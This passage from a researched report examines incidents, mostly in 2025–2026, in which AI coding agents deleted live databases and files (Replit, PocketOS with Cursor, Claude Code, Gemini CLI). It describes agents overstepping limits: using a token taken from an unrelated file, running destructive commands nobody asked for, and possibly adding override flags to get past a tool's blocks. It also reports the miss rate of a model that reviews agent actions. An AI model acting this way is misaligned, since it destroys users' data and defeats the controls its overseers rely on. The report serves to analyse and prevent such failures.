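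Replit states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. If a user asks about live data, the agent reads it from a continually updated, read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure, such as a new column, reach production only when the user publishes. Replit then flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy of production and waits for the user's approval.

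This would have stopped the command that the agent reported running in July 2025, or at least confined it to test data. In Platformer's *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*, Masad recalls telling critics of vibe coding that AI could solve any problem it created. Replit responded to the deletion with a more conventional safeguard, removing the agent's permission to write to production.

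This protection does not cover all live data. An application can use a database hosted by another company, such as Supabase, with the password stored in Replit's "Secrets" panel. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can check Secrets, and the read-only copy exists only for databases that Replit manages. If the stored password allows deletion, nothing in Replit's design prevents the agent from using it to delete data. A user could also give the agent the password to a Replit production database by pasting it into the chat, which Replit warns against in its documentation.

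Even with the approval step, users can approve a change that destroys data. Suppose the agent renames a column from "phone" to "mobile". Software that compares the old structure with the new one can treat this as one column removed and another added. Replit asks the user to confirm that it is a rename, and if the user doesn't, the production database drops the old column with every number in it. A programmer would probably see the danger, but someone who has never worked with a database might not, even with a warning on the screen.

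Code that the agent writes can also change live records, because it runs with the application's password once the user publishes it. A faulty clean-up routine could therefore delete customers' data long after the agent's session has ended. Invented records can also reach production, because Replit lets users of its older database system copy their development data into a new production database. Its documentation advises them to do so only if the data is safe to use in the live application.

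### Who was to blame

Sceptics largely blamed Lemkin. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation explicitly stated that a rollback also reverted database changes. Lemkin had believed the agent instead of checking the documentation. The Stack also thought the word "production" overstated the status of a quickly built pet project, and noted that he had published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events.

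Nobody outside Replit can check what Lemkin asked the agent to do just before the deletion, so the last objection still stands. The point about the manual is fair as far as recovery goes, but it doesn't explain why an agent under a code freeze could delete live data, and Masad did not use it as a defence. Replit called itself "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of a customer with no coding skills. Such a customer will naturally ask the agent for help, because it is the part of the product that answers questions.

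Lemkin concluded at the time that services like Replit could not enforce a code freeze and were not ready for non-programmers who wanted to build commercial software. SaaStr recommended them for prototypes and applications that a business could lose without serious harm. heise reports that he also warned users to be completely sure which data an agent can touch, because it will touch that data. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, said in TechTarget that software development should never rely on AI guardrails alone, and that organisations should enforce the controls professional developers already know.

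Lemkin kept using Replit. He later called himself a "mass convert" to vibe coding, and SaaStr says it has built more than 12 applications this way. Replit made him the subject of a customer story, *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*, so he is not a detached observer. But his advice in SaaStr's guide reflects the incident. He tells readers to learn the rollback system well, test everything themselves and set aside about a month for a real business application, with 60% of that time for testing. He also says that anyone who handles sensitive data without security expertise should not vibe code at all.

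## Later deletions and the limits placed on agents

Replit took away its agent's permission to change production databases, but many coding agents run on programmers' own computers, where they can use any key they find. In April 2026 an agent with a newer model used such a key to delete a small company's live data.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of what happened on Friday 24 April. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login details. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk space that holds a database's files, at the hosting company Railway.

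To do this, the agent needed an access token for Railway's API, which lets programs control Railway's services. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent a single deletion request. Nine seconds later, the production database was gone, along with the backups Railway had attached to the same volume.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. He says that Railway never warned him it could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Railway disputes the second claim. In the company's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that this token covered Crane's whole account but that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, down to a single environment. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create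 a token gave it too much access.

A narrower token might not have saved the database, though. A token limited to staging would have, but Crane wanted to manage web addresses, probably for the live service. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the one for outside applications has separate permissions for particular kinds of action, so a project token for production could have allowed the same deletion.

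The agent's reason for deleting the production volume is less certain. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, which has the same weakness as the Replit agent's confession. The agent also listed the safety rules it had broken, but the rule it quoted about destructive actions covered commands for Git, the system that records changes to code, and didn't mention requests to a hosting company.

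Many early reports described a permanent loss because Crane published his post before Railway had recovered anything. He had restored a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all of it back. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters in addition to the backups that its customers set up. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, but he doesn't say which copy Railway restored.

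In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026) that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane had connected. Crane wrote in his post that he had contacted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted a reply from Cooper, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible.

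Cooper blamed both a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully privileged token and an old part of Railway's API that lacked delayed deletion. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay there. Leib also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but the article includes no reply from either. Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems.

### Deletions with other tools

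Agents from several companies have deleted data in similar ways. In July 2025, the same month as Lemkin's loss, Google's Gemini CLI tried to move a product manager's files into a folder it had failed to create. According to the user's analysis, each file then overwrote the one before it.

A year later, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal project's live database at the hosting company Supabase. Antipov (2026) explains in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* how the agent emptied it with Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure. Prisma works out what the structure should be by replaying all past changes in a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes first. The agent gave it the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma then wiped all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from an outdated set of files that lacked two of them. The agent stopped and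 reported the damage a few minutes later. Antipov and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) both report that the developer could recover or rebuild most of the content.

In September 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted live files during a clean-up on a Windows computer. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment for software that analyses stock options. The environment contained junctions, links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the files behind them. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* gives the exact count as 48,218 and traces the story to a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. According to the headline of *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé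 en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written the clean-up script itself. cc-safe-setup, a third-party list of Claude Code deletions, includes an earlier report of a whole user directory lost through a junction.

In the thinnest of these reports, from October, Tom's Hardware said that an agent with access to the production server had wiped a finished season of a television programme (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

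| Case | Task | Permission held | Lost | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Move files to a new folder | Run file commands on the user's computer | Project files | No recovery reported |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Repair a website's database structure | Change the live database | Contents of 22 tables | Most of the content |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Rebuild a test environment | Delete files, including those behind links | 48,218 files and the Git history | Git history unrecoverable |
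| Television edit, October 2026 | Unclear | Access to the production server | A finished season, months of work | Unclear; the show reportedly could not air |

Users of other products have described similar losses. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex reports losing about 240 GB of data outside the project folder. *Critical Bug Report* reports that Google's Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, wiped a Supabase database while trying to reset an administrator's password.

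### Narrow credentials and separate environments

Read-only access, which Replit's agent now has to production data, would have protected the Supabase database, and a token that could only change web addresses would have protected PocketOS. Such narrow credentials take more work to manage, because somebody has to create one for each kind of job and add permissions when a legitimate task fails. The hosting company also has to offer credentials that are narrow enough.

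PocketOS had not given the agent the token to use in this task, but the agent could read the file that contained it. Restricting an agent's credentials therefore means choosing which ones to provide and also removing old keys from scripts and settings files, or storing them where the agent can't read them.

Separate environments would have helped in the Supabase case if the agent had held only the address and password of a test copy of the database. This requires running a second database and keeping it similar enough to the first for tests to be useful. PocketOS already had a staging environment, but it didn't help because the token worked in both staging and production.

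Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes another approach from Prisma, the maker of the tool in the Supabase case. Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no database reset command. It also won't apply a planned change unless the database exactly matches the plan's starting state. This design prevents the particular mistake Opus 5 made, though Madden is promoting the product and accepts that no tool can stop a program that has the database password from connecting directly.

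### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files, networks and services an agent can reach, whatever method the agent uses. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the project would have prevented the reported Codex loss. It could also have stopped the deletion through Windows junctions, provided it checked where each link led and the live files were outside the permitted area. At PocketOS, a sandbox could have hidden the file containing the token or blocked connections to Railway.

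A sandbox removes some of the access agents need to download packages, read documentation and test programs against outside services, so users must decide which connections to allow. It can also reduce the need for supervision, because the agent can do less damage. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut approval prompts in its own use of Claude Code by 84%.

A sandbox limits an agent only if someone configures it correctly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly.

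### Approval prompts and automatic checks

Requiring approval for every command gives users a chance to stop any of these deletions. After an agent deleted files from a user's drive, a reply in the forum thread *Cursor Deleted my D Drive* advised turning off automatic execution so that Cursor would ask before each command. But the constant interruptions weaken this protection. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of its prompts. That figure doesn't show how many people approved without reading, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

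In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one outdated worktree, a separate working copy of a project. Claude Code then suggested cleaning up the rest, and Gaubert admits he approved this without checking properly. Within 30 seconds, he lost all 29 active worktrees and every unsaved change in them.

Reading the command doesn't always reveal the danger either. Opus 5's command, `prisma migrate diff`, sounds like a harmless comparison, and the only sign of trouble was a database address in one of its settings. The request at PocketOS included the word "volumeDelete", but it identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers. A user who thought this was the staging volume could have read the whole request and still approved it.

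A confirmation step inside a tool is weaker still if the agent can give the confirmation itself. Madden notes that when some database tools block a command, they name the option that overrides the block. A model trying to finish its task may add that option. When Prisma 6.15 detects an agent, it therefore refuses to run its most destructive commands until a person consents. This safeguard works only if Prisma recognises both the agent and the dangerous command.

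Anthropic's automatic mode for Claude Code replaces many permission prompts with a model that reviews the agent's actions. In the company's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The sample is small, but a check with that miss rate can't be the only protection for irreplaceable data.

### Delayed deletion and protected backups

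Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but not those made through the API. It knew that the lack of a delay could hurt customers. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer reports that on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, they deleted the wrong volume, which held production data. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said.

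With the delay in place, Crane could have cancelled the deletion himself. But the delay means that the hosting company must store unwanted data for longer, and customers who need information erased at once must wait. It can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes a volume that was still listed after Railway had reported it deleted. meirelon assumed that the command had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful command.

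Delayed deletion of volumes doesn't protect data that an agent erases inside a database, as Opus 5 did. It also doesn't protect files on a personal computer, where such deletions usually bypass the Trash, according to a reply in *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*. In both cases, recovery depends on a backup.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. The credentials could delete Crane's attached backups but not Railway's off-site copies. Reddit users criticised the developer who lost 48,218 files for having no remote copy, which would have preserved at least the uploaded history. Independent backups take storage and effort, and they don't include changes made since the last copy. The Cursor user with the damaged drive had last made a backup six weeks earlier.

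### Who was at fault

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Commenters on Hacker News, a programmers' forum unrelated to the news site The Hacker News, mostly blamed Crane. Some pointed out that he had relied on Railway without checking how its tokens and backups worked, and had no independent copy of data that his customers' businesses depended on. They also thought it odd to expect an API to ask for a typed confirmation, since APIs exist so that programs can act without a person, and an agent could type the confirmation itself.

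That is a good objection to a simple "are you sure?" prompt, but it doesn't justify immediate, irreversible deletion. Other commenters noted that Amazon's cloud service lets customers protect a database from deletion until they make a separate request to remove the protection, and that Google's can keep backups for some days after a database is deleted. Railway decided that the old behaviour was unsafe and changed it. Madden argues that such losses are failures of tools more than of agents, because people have long made the same mistakes with these tools. The case of the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April supports this view.

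The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to delete and recreate an environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption of an AWS service in December 2025. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only the service customers use to examine their costs, in one region.

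Even if Amazon's explanation is correct, it doesn't clear the agent. Broad access made the deletion possible, but someone or something still chose to delete the environment. At PocketOS, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or to use a key from an unrelated file, and a careful employee would have asked first. Better models could make such choices rarer. But Crane and Railway could each have prevented or quickly reversed the loss without changing the model, so they bear more of the responsibility for the extent of the damage.

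### Why nobody knows the failure rate

Publicly reported incidents show what can go wrong but not how often it does. People post about a deleted database, not about the thousands of sessions in which nothing went wrong. They may also keep quiet about a loss that would embarrass them or alarm their customers. More reports could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested in them.

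Many cases also rest on one person's account, and that person may have misidentified the cause. One user blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping out uncommitted changes, then reported in an update quoted on Hacker News that one of their own tools had been resetting the folder. In the case of the lost Documents folder, someone on Cursor's forum first asked whether Cursor's agent or Claude Code had been running.

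Tallies by security companies don't solve this. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells products for controlling agents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Even if every case is genuine, the count doesn't give a failure rate without the total number of sessions. The rate would be one failure in about 5,300 sessions if the total were a million, and one in 5.3 million if it were a billion.

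Laboratory tests have a known number of attempts. OpenAI's November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives the model a score of 0.75 for avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. These scores help compare the two models, but they don't measure how often either destroys data in ordinary sessions, because the test concentrates on situations where destruction is likely. Estimating that rate would require agent makers to publish how many sessions take place and how many end in unwanted deletions, including those that users never post about.
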